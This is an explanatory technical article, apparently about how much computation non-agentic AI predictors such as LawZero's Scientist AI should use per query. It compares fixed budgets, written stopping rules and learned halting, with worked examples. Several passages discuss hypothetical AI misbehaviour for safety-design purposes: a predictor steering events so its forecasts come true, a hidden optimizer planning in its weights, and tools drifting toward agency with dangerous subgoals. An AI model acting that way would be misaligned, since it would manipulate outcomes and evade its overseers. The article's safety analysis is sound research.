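# Fixed Inference Budgets and Learned Compute Allocation in Non-Agentic AI

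## Ways of deciding how much a model computes

An AI model's inference budget is the amount of computation it may use to answer a single query. Engineers measure this budget in network layers, repeated steps, sampled answers, or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), depending on the model.

A predictor is a model that receives a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Suppose one user submits "17 is a prime number" and another submits "1,000,009 is a prime number". A person checking the first by hand would only need to divide 17 by 2 and by 3. For the second, a person trying each prime in order would find the first divisor, 293, on the sixty-second try. A neural network need not use trial division, but it too has to do far more work for the second statement, even though the two look alike. A fixed budget of ten divisions per number would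 be eight more than 17 needs and too few to decide 1,000,009. There are several quite different ways to decide how much work each query gets.

### Where computation can be added

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of the input through all of a network's layers. A plain network with 40 layers applies all 40 to every input, however easy it is.

Some networks, called looped models, refine the same internal state by applying one block of layers to it several times. Extra steps deepen the computation without enlarging the network. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) shows roughly how much the number of steps needed varies between inputs. Its model always ran 24 steps. The researchers recorded the model's predicted next token after every step, at 65,536 positions in its training documents, and noted the step from which the prediction stayed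 the same. About half the predictions had settled by step 16, while roughly a fifth changed at the last step. These figures overstate how much computation could be saved in practice, because nobody can tell that a prediction has settled until all 24 steps have run.

A surrounding program can also increase computation by running the model repeatedly. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and the program can collect, say, twenty of them and take the average or the majority. The model can also write out its working before it answers. Each token of working requires another forward pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare a network's immediate output to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1,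 or fast intuitive judgement, and compare time spent generating explanations and proofs to the slower System 2.

### Who decides, and when

A fixed budget is an amount of computation that a designer chooses in advance and applies to every query. An operator-set budget is an amount or limit that a person or a surrounding program picks for a query or a class of queries. A hand-coded stopping rule is a written test that ends the computation, such as "stop when the answer no longer changes". In learned allocation, a trained component sets the amount. These methods also differ in when the amount is decided, as the examples in the table show.

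| Who decides | Before the query | On seeing the query | During the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 24 refinement steps for every input | – | – |
| Operator | 50 samples for medical questions, 5 for all others | a user asks for extra effort on one question | a user cuts off a long answer |
| Written rule | – | more samples for longer questions | stop when two successive steps agree |
| Trained component | – | a small network estimates difficulty and assigns a number of steps | a trained output ends the loop |

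A rule or trained component that runs before any query arrives can only set the same amount of compute for every query, which is a fixed budget.

The trained output in the last cell is a halting unit, which signals after each refinement step whether to stop. Training often includes a ponder cost, a loss term that penalizes the network for each step, because otherwise nothing discourages it from taking more steps. *RecurTrace* (2026) compared how many loops a model with such a unit used on easy and hard mathematics questions, counting a question as hard if the model got it wrong after one loop. The model used an average of 3.10 loops on hard questions and 2.50 on easy ones. The difference was modest but appeared in all eight training runs, and the most common number of loops was two for both groups.

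Any of these schemes can be combined with a hard cap, a maximum amount of computation that no rule or trained component can exceed. *Learning When to Think* (2026) compares networks that always stop after 1, 2, 4 or 8 refinement steps with one that learns when to stop, all under the same caps. Networks with the same cap can still use different amounts of computation, since one with a cap of eight steps may stop after three. Testing whether a network uses its steps well therefore requires a compute-matched comparison, in which the methods use the same total computation. For this reason, the study includes a separate test that equalises average depth.

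### Adaptive does not mean learned

A stopping rule can adapt to the difficulty of a question without being trained. A person testing whether a number is prime can divide it by successive primes and stop at the first divisor, or once the next prime exceeds the number's square root. This takes two divisions for 17 and sixty-two for 1,000,009.

Simple stopping rules can also work for neural networks. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) examined models trained to make useful intermediate predictions but not to decide when to stop on particular inputs. After training, the researchers added simple tests, such as stopping once the leading answer had enough probability. These tests recovered efficient early stopping on synthetic tasks, including deciding whether a string of up to 40 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) reports a broader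 test from earlier work on Ouro, a looped language model. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Ouro's trained exit gate was the best method at every budget, but a simple threshold on how much the internal state had just changed came within one or two points of it.

A design without learned allocation can therefore still adapt how much it computes. Training still influences when the written test is triggered, because the test uses numbers that a trained network produces, such as its confidence. But the test itself is not learned, and an engineer can read and change it.

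### The value of a computation

Researchers studied how to decide what to compute long before language models existed. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay asks how long an agent should think before acting and which computations will best inform its decision. Metalevel control means choosing which computations to run and when to stop, as opposed to running them. In a chess program, choosing a move is the object-level decision, while choosing which lines of play to explore is the metalevel one. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver who must react quickly to a sudden obstacle with someone choosing a retirement investment, who needs to deliberate slowly.

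Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the problem its standard form in the late 1980s, building on earlier proposals by James Matheson and I. J. Good. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the resulting decision, minus the cost of computing. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and one more refinement step costs 0.05:

- Hard question: the chance of being right would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, so the value is 0.75 − 0.60 − 0.05 = +0.10. Continue.
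- Easy question: the chance would rise from 0.98 to 0.99, so the value is 0.99 − 0.98 − 0.05 = −0.04. Stop.

Russell and Wefald turned this into a procedure that repeatedly performs the computation with the highest expected net value, then acts when no computation has a positive value. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), their program beat a standard alpha-beta search at the board game Othello while expanding far fewer positions. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), first presented in 1990, refined the procedure. The new version won six games to two against alpha-beta search to a fixed depth of six moves, and generated 76,371 positions, about a sixtieth of the opponent's 4.6 million. The match was only eight games long. The program had no trained controller, but it did rely on statistics gathered from Othello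 positions.

A program that looks only one step ahead can stop computing too early, as an example in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows. The program must choose between two options. Option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal odds, and the program can simulate B, but each simulation slightly lowers its score. Suppose the first simulation succeeds. B now looks better, with an expected success rate of 5/9. Another success would strengthen the case for B, and a failure would only make the two options equal, so one more simulation can't lead to a better choice. The one-step rule therefore stops. But two failures in a row would make A the better choice, so if the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy keeps going. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends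 more computation, the optimal policy also computes, so the rule can stop too early but never too late.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which counts the improvement from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations in the sequence. Stopping has a value of zero. Calculating this value exactly itself takes a lot of computation. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the metalevel problem is often harder than the problem it is supposed to help with. They describe the lookahead limits in chess programs as simple approximations to metalevel rationality that have proved useful in practice. In this view, a fixed budget is also a metalevel decision, which a designer makes once for all queries. Russell and Subramanian would judge the whole program by how well it does with the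 resources it has, and by that standard a fixed budget can be the right choice wherever estimating difficulty takes more computation than it saves.

The alternative is to do most of the computation needed for this decision during training. *Learning to select computations* treats the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The states are the system's beliefs, the actions are computations, and the rewards are the quality of the final decision minus a penalty for the computations used. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, is designed for such problems, but it is also the kind of training that people who want non-agentic AI have most reason to avoid.

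### Why the choice matters for non-agentic AI

A non-agentic AI is one that does not choose its outputs in order to bring about some result in the world. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed a non-agentic predictor called Scientist AI in 2025, divide agency into three properties that come in degrees: affordances (the range of available actions), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A chess program is goal-directed because it selects moves that help it win, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, on their account, because its training favours no state of the world over another.

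A component that chooses its own computations seems to have a little of all three properties. It can stop or continue, its training ranks these options by their results, and it has to predict which will work better. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen lists the amount of computation among the actions a network can take inside a single calculation, along with choices about which inputs to attend to. Branwen argues that methods for learning outward actions also work for learning how long to compute, and that predictors with such choices will outperform those without. Competition would then push builders of tools to add these choices, gradually moving the tools toward being agents. Branwen also warns that a very capable tool will contain its own search and planning processes, which might arrive at dangerous subgoals while planning how to plan.

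Part of this argument is close to a tautology, because a system that can choose can always do what the fixed system would have done, so with enough training data it should do no worse. How much better it does is an empirical question. The essay also cites clinical-style trials that test a hypothesis in stages and often finish with a fraction of the usual sample. Those trials typically stop by a rule that statisticians wrote beforehand, so they are evidence for adaptation but don't show whether the control should be learned.

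Learning when to halt is also further from having goals than it first appears. For Bengio and colleagues, goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes in the environment, and pursuing them requires persistent memory. A halting unit that weighs accuracy against its number of steps, and starts afresh with every query, has no evident preference about the outside world. It makes more sense to worry about where the training could lead. Rewarding a network for choosing computations by their results trains it to match means to ends, and a designer who wants no goals at all may prefer to avoid such training.

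A designer considering a fixed budget needs to know how much accuracy it loses and how much computation it wastes, compared with both learned allocation and written rules that adapt. The designer also needs to know whether fixing the budget removes metalevel control from the model. Metalevel control covers which computations run and when they stop, and a fixed budget settles only when they stop. Training still shapes what the layers do with the steps they have. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put whatever agency their system needs into program code that people can audit, but they still consider an optimizer hidden in the predictor's weights a concern.

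## What published designs for non-agentic predictors say about run-time computation

Yoshua Bengio's Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a predictor called Scientist AI. Neither of its two main design papers calls for a fixed inference budget. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and co-authors suggest letting the predictor spend longer on some queries than on others. In the 2026 paper, they add a trained component that chooses which intermediate questions to work through. A design that rules out learned allocation altogether is therefore stricter than the published Scientist AI design.

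### A variable-time component

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues split the system into a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, a neural network that uses those theories to answer questions. Exact answers usually take too much computation. To calculate the probability that it has rained, given that the grass is wet, the network would have to add up every combination of weather and other causes, including causes that aren't in the question, such as a sprinkler. Some methods search through the possible explanations again for each query, but they can be slow and inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues prefer amortized inference, which does most of the computation once, by training the network on examples that the world model generates. The trained network can then approximate the sum quickly.

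On its own, the network would have a fixed budget of one forward pass per query. But a finite network will answer some queries poorly in a single pass, so the paper suggests adding a "variable-time component", which generates explanations, arguments and proofs before the network outputs a probability. The paper compares this component to the search over future moves in the Go program AlphaGo, and to the written reasoning of recent language models.

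They suggest training this component as a GFlowNet, a network that learns to sample outputs in proportion to a score. If one explanation scores twice as high as another, a well-trained GFlowNet produces it about twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push towards a single high-scoring explanation and could drop the rest. The score would be higher for short explanations that reduce uncertainty in the prediction for the question at hand.

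This is learned allocation, though the authors don't use the term. The preference for short explanations works like a ponder cost, since every extra word takes computation. The preference for explanations that reduce uncertainty selects computations by their effect on the answer, much as Russell and Wefald's procedure does. The authors set no maximum length and don't explain how the component would detect that an explanation was sufficient.

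The published designs describe computational uncertainty, which is the part of a prediction's error that more computation, rather than more data, would remove. Bengio and colleagues want to estimate it so that a safety filter can be stricter when a prediction is unreliable. A hand-coded stopping rule could use the same estimate, for example by having the predictor generate explanations until the uncertainty falls below 0.05.

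A small fixed budget might also make the system easier to attack. Attackers can search for queries that the network's quick answer gets wrong, and the authors hope to counter them at run time by generating explanations that reduce the uncertainty an attacker exploits. With a fixed budget, an attacker would only need to find a query that requires more deliberation than the budget allows. But the authors also count scarce computation as a safeguard, because hidden planning would use up capacity that the network needs for accurate prediction.

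### One query, step by step

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues specified the slow route more concretely. The Predictor receives a context along with each statement. They also train an Explainer, a generative model that proposes further statements whose truth would help settle the query. The Predictor can answer directly, or the system can average over the Explainer's statements.

Suppose the context is "The weather service announced on Friday that a storm will reach the island by Monday", and the statement is "The Monday ferry will sail". With invented numbers, the process would run as follows:

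1. On the direct route, the Predictor runs once and returns 0.40.
2. On the slower route, the Explainer first proposes a set of statements. Because the context reports somebody's claim, the design obliges the Explainer to include the truth of that claim: "A storm will reach the island by Monday". Suppose this is the whole set.
3. The Predictor gives the storm statement a probability of 0.8, and the program draws "true" or "false" with those odds.
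4. The Predictor evaluates the ferry statement again with the drawn value added to the context. It returns 0.1 if the storm comes and 0.9 if it doesn't.
5. The program repeats the draw and averages the results. Five draws, of which four come out "true", give (4 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.26.
6. The scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some harm, which the designers have specified, would be if it released 0.26, and how likely if it released nothing. If releasing the number raises the risk by too much, the scaffold withholds it.

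A single draw would have produced either 0.1 or 0.9, so the number of draws matters a great deal.

Each draw takes one Predictor run for every statement in the set and one more for the original query. Twenty draws with sets of three statements therefore take 20 × 4 = 80 runs, not counting the Explainer's work. The two questions about harm are also Predictor queries, so using the slow route for them as well as the original query brings the total to 240 runs.

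Some predictions need even more computation, because releasing them changes the outcome. If islanders read that the ferry probably won't sail, passengers may stay at home and the operator may cancel. The scaffold then has to search for a probability that the Predictor would still give after taking its release into account, and each candidate requires further runs of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept an approximate solution where no exact one exists, but they set no limit on the search.

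### Choices the design leaves open

| Run-time choice | Who makes it in the 2026 design |
|---|---|
| Answer directly or average | Not specified |
| Which statements to evaluate | The trained Explainer, which must include the truth of any reported claim |
| How many statements go in a set | The Explainer, which should keep the set small |
| How many sets to sample | Not specified |
| When to stop sampling | Not specified |
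| Whether to release the answer | The scaffold, using a written threshold |

An engineer could fill these gaps with a constant, such as twenty sets for every query, but the amount of computation would still vary because the Explainer influences how large each set is. Twenty sets of one statement take 40 Predictor runs, while twenty sets of five take 120. A fixed budget would also require a fixed set size.

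Even then, the trained Explainer would choose which computations the system runs, which is the part of metalevel control that a fixed budget does not settle. In the ferry example, it might propose a statement about the ship's engine or about how the operator behaved in earlier storms. This choice affects the answer only when the Predictor is imperfect. If the Predictor matched its target exactly, every set of statements would lead to the same average in the long run, by the law of total probability. Such a Predictor would also give 0.26 on the direct route, so the Explainer would be unnecessary.

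This kind of control is at least open to inspection. The Explainer generates its statements in ordinary language, and the system can return them with the answer, so anyone who suspected that they left out inconvenient considerations could check. The Explainer also can't set the probabilities that its statements are true, because those come from the Predictor.

### Averaging in current language models

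No results from a trained Predictor and Explainer appear to have been published yet. The closest evidence comes from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested whether two ways of getting a probability from a language model agree, using seven ordinary models. Each model read a short set of records, such as a news source's track record, and estimated the probability of an answer directly. In separate calls, it estimated how likely each state of a hidden factor was (for instance, whether the source was careful or careless) and how likely the answer was given each state. Potash combined these estimates into a second probability and compared it with the first.

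The best models were nearly consistent. The two estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Several others had much larger gaps, especially on questions that chained several claims together and described the evidence only in words.

More samples would help some of these models more than others. Potash asked some of the questions in three different wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps. GLM's gap came mostly from random variation, which averaging repeated answers would reduce. Gemini's answers also varied, but they had a larger inconsistency that persisted across the wordings, and repeating the questions would not remove it.

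The slower estimate wasn't always better. When Gemini's two estimates clearly disagreed, the combined one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. In such cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger errors in their combined estimates than in their direct ones. Longer reasoning also wasn't associated with more consistent answers. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok 4.7 used 7,200 and had a gap more than twice as large.

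None of these models had the Scientist AI training, which penalises this sort of inconsistency, and Potash chose the hidden factors instead of leaving them to an Explainer. A Predictor with that training might do better. But an engineer who builds the slow route would still have to test whether it improves the answer before deciding how much computation to give it.

### What training may reward

A predictor that can influence events can make its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. To avoid creating this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process, including the choice between saved versions of the model, may favour a Predictor because of what happens when people receive its answers. The Predictor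 may still learn to forecast those effects when someone asks about them.

They also state the requirement as a symmetry. Some relabellings of the possible futures leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Training must treat a Predictor and its counterpart under any such relabelling in the same way. In one of their examples, a number moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor with the required symmetry cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 on the right needs an equal pull towards −5 on the left. It could still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image, a gap they acknowledge.

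This does not forbid a learned stopping rule. Engineers could add a halting unit to the Predictor and train it on the fixed dataset, rewarding accurate answers and penalizing each step, because the reward would not depend on anything that happens after an answer goes out. Training it on user ratings, or on accuracy measured after release, would be forbidden. A company therefore could not use live customer data to teach the model how long to think, even though such data would show which answers users found worth waiting for.

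In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that developers could in principle use reinforcement learning to tune hyperparameters, the settings that training does not normally adjust, because the process would stay inside the computer and work on fixed data. The number of sets to sample is one such setting.

A ponder cost, which penalises computation during training, conflicts with Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the training objective have a single best solution, the exact Bayesian posterior (the probability that follows from the prior and the data). The penalty moves that solution. Suppose the exact answer is 0.90, and the network reaches 0.88 after four steps and 0.90 after ten. Stopping early adds 0.0004 in squared error. If the penalty for the six extra steps adds 0.001, training will favour 0.88. Engineers could avoid this by training the halting unit on a separate loss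 that cannot alter the Predictor's weights, or by replacing the penalty with a hard cap on computation. The deployed system would still sometimes stop at 0.88, but the loss used to train the Predictor would no longer favour that answer.

The symmetry requirement doesn't cover running time, because the 2026 paper defines a Predictor as a function from queries to probabilities. Two networks that give identical answers count as the same Predictor even if one takes three steps and the other thirty. Users can see how long an answer takes, so a safety argument for a Predictor with learned halting would need a definition that includes the time as well as the answer.

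The paper comes closest to the subject in an appendix on tool use, such as searching a database or running a simulation. Bengio and colleagues allow a tool call only if it makes the answer to the current query more accurate and its result enters the Predictor as information to take into account. If a learned component selects the calls, its success should be measured by improvement in the training objective, not by effects in the world. The same standard also suits extra refinement steps, although they are not tool calls. A learned stopping rule would then depend on how much closer each step brings the answer to the posterior.

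This standard leaves two practical problems. First, nobody knows the posterior at run time, so the component would have to predict the improvement from what it saw in training. The 2025 paper's plan for choosing scientific experiments offers a possible model, in which one network learns from simulated outcomes to estimate how informative an experiment would be. Second, the standard gives no reason to stop as long as the next step is expected to help a little. In Russell and Wefald's terms, it supplies the benefit of a computation but not its cost. Somebody has to decide how much improvement justifies another step or impose a hard cap, so even a learned rule would depend on an operator's decision.

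The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it can't save computation on easy queries and use it later on hard ones. If queries shared a budget, the scaffold would have to track how much had been used.

### The case for letting tools choose

The strictest approach would give up learned control over computation. One of Branwen's arguments against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that image-recognition networks with adaptive computation will be faster at a given accuracy than networks with a fixed number of iterations. Branwen reasons that most inputs are easy because they lie far from any boundary between categories, so a network that always runs every step wastes most of its computation on them.

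The research on adaptive computation that Branwen cites dates from 2016 to 2021, before the looped language models that are the closest comparison today. Branwen also concedes that systems that learn to make such choices are harder to build, can need much more computation in training, and may use up data learning the choices. Branwen still expects them to perform better eventually, and the gap to grow as datasets and hardware improve.

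Like the clinical-style trials, some of the essay's other examples involve no learned control. One is the neural ODE, a network whose output is the solution of a differential equation. A standard numerical solver computes the solution, taking as many steps as it needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Branwen says the solver can also count as a kind of agent, but it is an ordinary, untrained algorithm with a specified tolerance. A definition this broad would also count a program that tests for prime numbers and stops at the first divisor as an agent to some small degree.

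In queueing theory, if each new arrival looks at two queues and joins the shorter one, the longest waits are far shorter than if everyone joins a queue at random, and looking at a third queue adds little. Compute budgets may not behave like queues, but the example suggests that an operator who offers just two settings, quick and slow, could get much of the benefit of a finer choice.

In the essay, Branwen argues against hand-coded rules by quoting the Google engineer Jeff Dean, who suggested that learning could help anywhere programmers now use heuristics to make decisions. A hand-coded stopping rule is a heuristic, so Dean's suggestion would apply to it. The gain from learning can be small, though, as it was for Ouro's trained exit gate.

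### Moving the choice into the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues address the related objection that AI systems must gather information and adapt as they run to be competitive, so a non-agentic system would fall behind. They reply that the scaffold can search, call tools and adapt, while the Predictor only answers questions. The scaffold must make every selection by explicit criteria that people have audited. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may then be an agent, even if the Predictor isn't.

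A program could therefore apply the stopping rule. It might sample sets of statements until the last ten sets have changed the average by less than 0.01, up to a maximum of one hundred sets, so the amount of computation would vary with the query. A scaffold could also compare the direct answer with the average and, if they disagree, continue sampling or withhold the answer. Potash's results give this second rule some support. In all seven models, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors, and the scaffold can measure the gap without knowing the right answer.

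The reply works well for decisions about how many sets to sample and when to stop, but less well for the choice of statements. Bengio and colleagues treat the Explainer's reasoning as part of the Predictor's full answer, while their auditing requirement applies to selections outside the Predictor. People can read the statements the Explainer proposed, but what led it to propose those statements remains in trained weights. Writing the proposals by hand would remove this problem, but no programmer could list in advance the considerations that matter for every possible question.

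The scaffold reply also does not refute Branwen's claim about efficiency. It shows where a system could keep its adaptive choices, but not that choices written into the scaffold are as good as learned ones. The 2026 paper contains no experiments that compare the two.

### No implementation yet

As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published an implementation, or a fuller specification of the Explainer. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's 2 July announcement of the safety paper, presents the work as a mathematical framework. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero promised to return to the Explainer in later posts. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, is a non-technical overview of the design. On 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article on a Canadian website, still described the system as something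 researchers were building.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose continuing the training of an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and data to test whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. This experiment could be done before the full system is built. Researchers could also use the resulting model to test run-time computation directly, by varying the number of sets and comparing a fixed number with written and learned stopping rules.

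## Mathematical results on the cost of a fixed budget

Until someone runs such a comparison, mathematics gives the clearest estimates of what is lost by fixing the budget. A designer can get full accuracy by setting the budget high enough for the hardest expected inputs and accepting wasted compute on easier ones. But any constant budget still limits how hard a problem the model can solve. Trial division shows both problems.

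In the earlier example, ten divisions were too few to decide whether 1,000,009 is prime. A budget of 168 divisions, one for each prime below 1,000, is enough, but the program then performs 166 unnecessary divisions on 17.

Even with 168 divisions, the program can't detect that 1,018,081 is composite, because its only prime factor is 1,009. Any other constant number of divisions would also fail on some number, so the budget must grow with the input for the program to work on all numbers.

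### Easy and hard inputs

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis calculate the waste from a fixed budget in a simple case. They assume a fraction ε of inputs are hard. On an easy input, the network reaches its best score after one refinement step. A hard input needs K steps, and stopping after d < K steps lowers the score by at least Δ(1 − d/K), where Δ sets the scale of the loss.

An ideal allocator gives each easy input one step and each hard input K steps. It loses no score and averages b = 1 + ε(K − 1) steps. The theorem covers every schedule that ignores the input, including those that pick the number of steps at random. If such a schedule averages at most b steps, its average score is at least εΔ(1 − b/K) below the ideal allocator's.

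Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, K is 8 and Δ is 1. The ideal allocator averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 steps. An input-blind schedule with the same average falls short of the ideal by at least 0.1 × (1 − 1.7/8), or about 0.079. The table assumes that hard inputs lose only the minimum.

| Schedule | Average steps | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal allocator | 1.7 | 0 |
| One step for every input | 1 | 0.088 |
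| Eight steps for a random 10% of inputs, one for the rest | 1.7 | 0.079 |
| Four steps for every input | 4 | 0.050 |
| Eight steps for every input | 8 | 0 |

The random schedule has the same mix of short and long runs as the ideal allocator, but it assigns them at random, so 90% of the hard inputs get a single step. Each step up to the eighth recovers the same amount on a hard input, and later steps recover nothing, so a schedule that ignores difficulty can't gain by mixing short and long runs. To avoid any loss, it has to run eight steps on every input, which is 4.7 times the ideal allocator's average.

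Substituting b into the bound gives Δε(1 − ε)(K − 1)/K. This is largest when half the inputs are hard, and it is always less than Δ/4. A blind schedule therefore loses little at equal computation when nearly all inputs are hard or nearly all are easy.

Rare hard inputs still require a large fixed budget if the designer insists on full accuracy, because the budget has to cover the hardest input, while the ideal allocator's compute use depends only on the average number of steps needed. Suppose one input in a thousand, previously easy, now needs 1,000 steps. The ideal average rises from 1.7 to 2.7 steps, and the fixed budget rises from 8 to 1,000. Salla and Stepputtis also prove a version of the theorem with several levels of difficulty, in which each level adds to the ideal average only in proportion to how common it is.

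A real allocator, unlike the ideal one, has to detect which inputs are hard. If a detector flags 80% of the hard inputs and 10% of the easy ones, giving eight steps to every flagged input would take an average of 2.19 steps per input and fall short by 0.018, compared with 0.073 for a blind schedule with the same average. So even a mediocre detector provides most of the benefit, but one that flags easy and hard inputs equally often is equivalent to allocating steps by lottery.

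In this example, even a perfect detector is worth running only if it takes less computation than the 6.3 steps per input it saves compared with a fixed budget of eight steps. The theorem does not show whether a network can learn to detect difficulty with so little computation, which Salla and Stepputtis test separately. Under the theorem, a written rule that separated easy from hard inputs as well as a trained detector would save just as many steps.

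Two of the theorem's assumptions matter for a predictor. The first is that extra steps never harm an easy input. If they did, the large fixed budget would reduce accuracy as well as waste time. The second is that both schedules receive the same mix of inputs. Salla and Stepputtis study simulated robots, whose actions change the situations they face next, so the theorem needs further conditions to apply to a robot's total reward. A predictor that answers unrelated queries one at a time does not need these conditions.

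### Stopping a vote early

A written rule can reduce the number of samples that majority voting needs. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a program samples answers to find the more common one. If the program takes a majority vote over a fixed number of samples, the smallest odd number that keeps the chance of B winning below 5% is 67. With 65 samples, the chance is 5.1%.

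*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that checks after each observation whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. Here the test compares the possibility that A is the 60% answer with the possibility that B is. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each B divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of As and the number of Bs.

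1. The program keeps drawing until one answer leads by eight, which gives odds of 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 to 1.
2. It then picks the wrong answer with probability 1/(1 + 25.6), or 3.8%. A required lead of seven would give 5.5%, which is too high.
3. A's lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per draw on average. Its average final lead is 8 × (0.962 − 0.038) = 7.4, so the program needs about 7.4/0.2 = 37 draws.

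A vote with a fixed number of draws would need about 77 to get its error down to 3.8%. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test can use fewer observations on average, whichever of the two possibilities is true.

The required lead comes from arithmetic, so no part of this rule is learned. The table shows that the rule still adapts to questions it was not designed for.

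| Share of the more common answer | Average draws to a lead of eight | Error | Error with 67 fixed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 43 million | negligible |
| 75% | 16 | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 60% | 37 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 55% | 53 | 16.7% | 20.5% |

Individual votes can run much longer than the average. At 60%, about 11% of them take more than 67 draws and 3% take more than 100, so an operator may still want a hard cap. The rule finds only the answer the model gives most often, so if the model is usually wrong about a question, the program will reach the wrong answer quickly and with high confidence.

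*ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to language models instead of drawing a fixed 40 samples, and notes that other researchers have used 40 or 64. The main practical difficulty is that the gap between the answers isn't known in advance. A rule designed for 60% makes far more errors than intended at 55%. According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), the number of samples that majority voting needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

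Some rules do not assume a gap in advance. *BARS* (2026) describes one called the Martingale Majority Certificate, which stops when the observed gap exceeds a safety margin. The margin has to be wide because the program checks the results after every draw, and each check is another chance to be misled. With a 5% error allowance, the margin shrinks to the true gap after about ten draws if the answers split 90 to 10, but only after about 850 if they split 60 to 40. That is far more than a fixed vote of 67 draws, but the fixed vote has no guarantee when the gap is unknown.

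Simpler stopping rules save more compute but give weaker guarantees. Another method in *BARS* stops when the last few answers all agree, then takes the most common answer so far. With a window of three and a 60–40 split between two answers, a run of the less common answer comes first about 27% of the time. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) describes an intermediate approach that uses prior information about how often each answer occurs. This information could come from a model's past answers, so the boundary between written and learned rules isn't always sharp.

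### A restart schedule that needs no tuning

A schedule set before any query arrives can also do surprisingly well when the program can check whether it has succeeded. Many search procedures make random choices and take an unpredictable time to finish, but always give a correct result if they do. A search for a mathematical proof is an example, because a proof checker can confirm the result.

Suppose a search finishes in 10 steps half the time and otherwise takes a million. Letting it run takes 500,005 steps on average. A program that stops after 10 steps and starts again needs only 20 on average, but this requires knowing that 10 is the right limit.

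In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that works without this knowledge. The program runs the search with limits of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each time it completes two runs with a given limit, it does one run with twice that limit. Shorter limits come up more often, so the program spends about the same total time on each limit. In the example, the first run of at least 10 steps starts after 64 steps, and the search finishes after about 137 steps on average.

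That is seven times the best possible average, but thousands of times lower than the average without restarts. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) explains that if the best schedule takes T steps on average, the universal schedule takes at most about T log T, up to a constant factor. In the worst case, no strategy without information about the running times can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

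The sequence of limits is the same for every query, but the total computation varies because the program stops when it succeeds. The schedule therefore falls between a fixed budget and an adaptive rule. It would suit a component that looks for proofs, but it would not help with a forecast such as whether the Monday ferry will sail, because no program can check a probability at the time of the forecast.

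### How many samples an average needs

Ideally, a system that averages over explanations would sample each one in proportion to its posterior probability, but a trained sampler only approximates this distribution. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each sample by its posterior probability divided by the probability that the sampler produces it.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate takes roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the sampler is from the correct distribution. D is the average natural logarithm of the weight over samples from the correct distribution, and its unit is the nat. A divergence of 2 nats requires about 7 samples, and one of 7 nats requires about 1,097.

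A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose the evidence rules out most explanations, and the sampler doesn't account for this but produces the remaining ones in the right proportions. If a fraction e⁻ᴰ of its samples are consistent with the evidence, each of those samples has a weight of eᴰ, and the divergence is D.

- At 2 nats, 13.5% of samples survive, so 100 samples contain about 14 useful ones.
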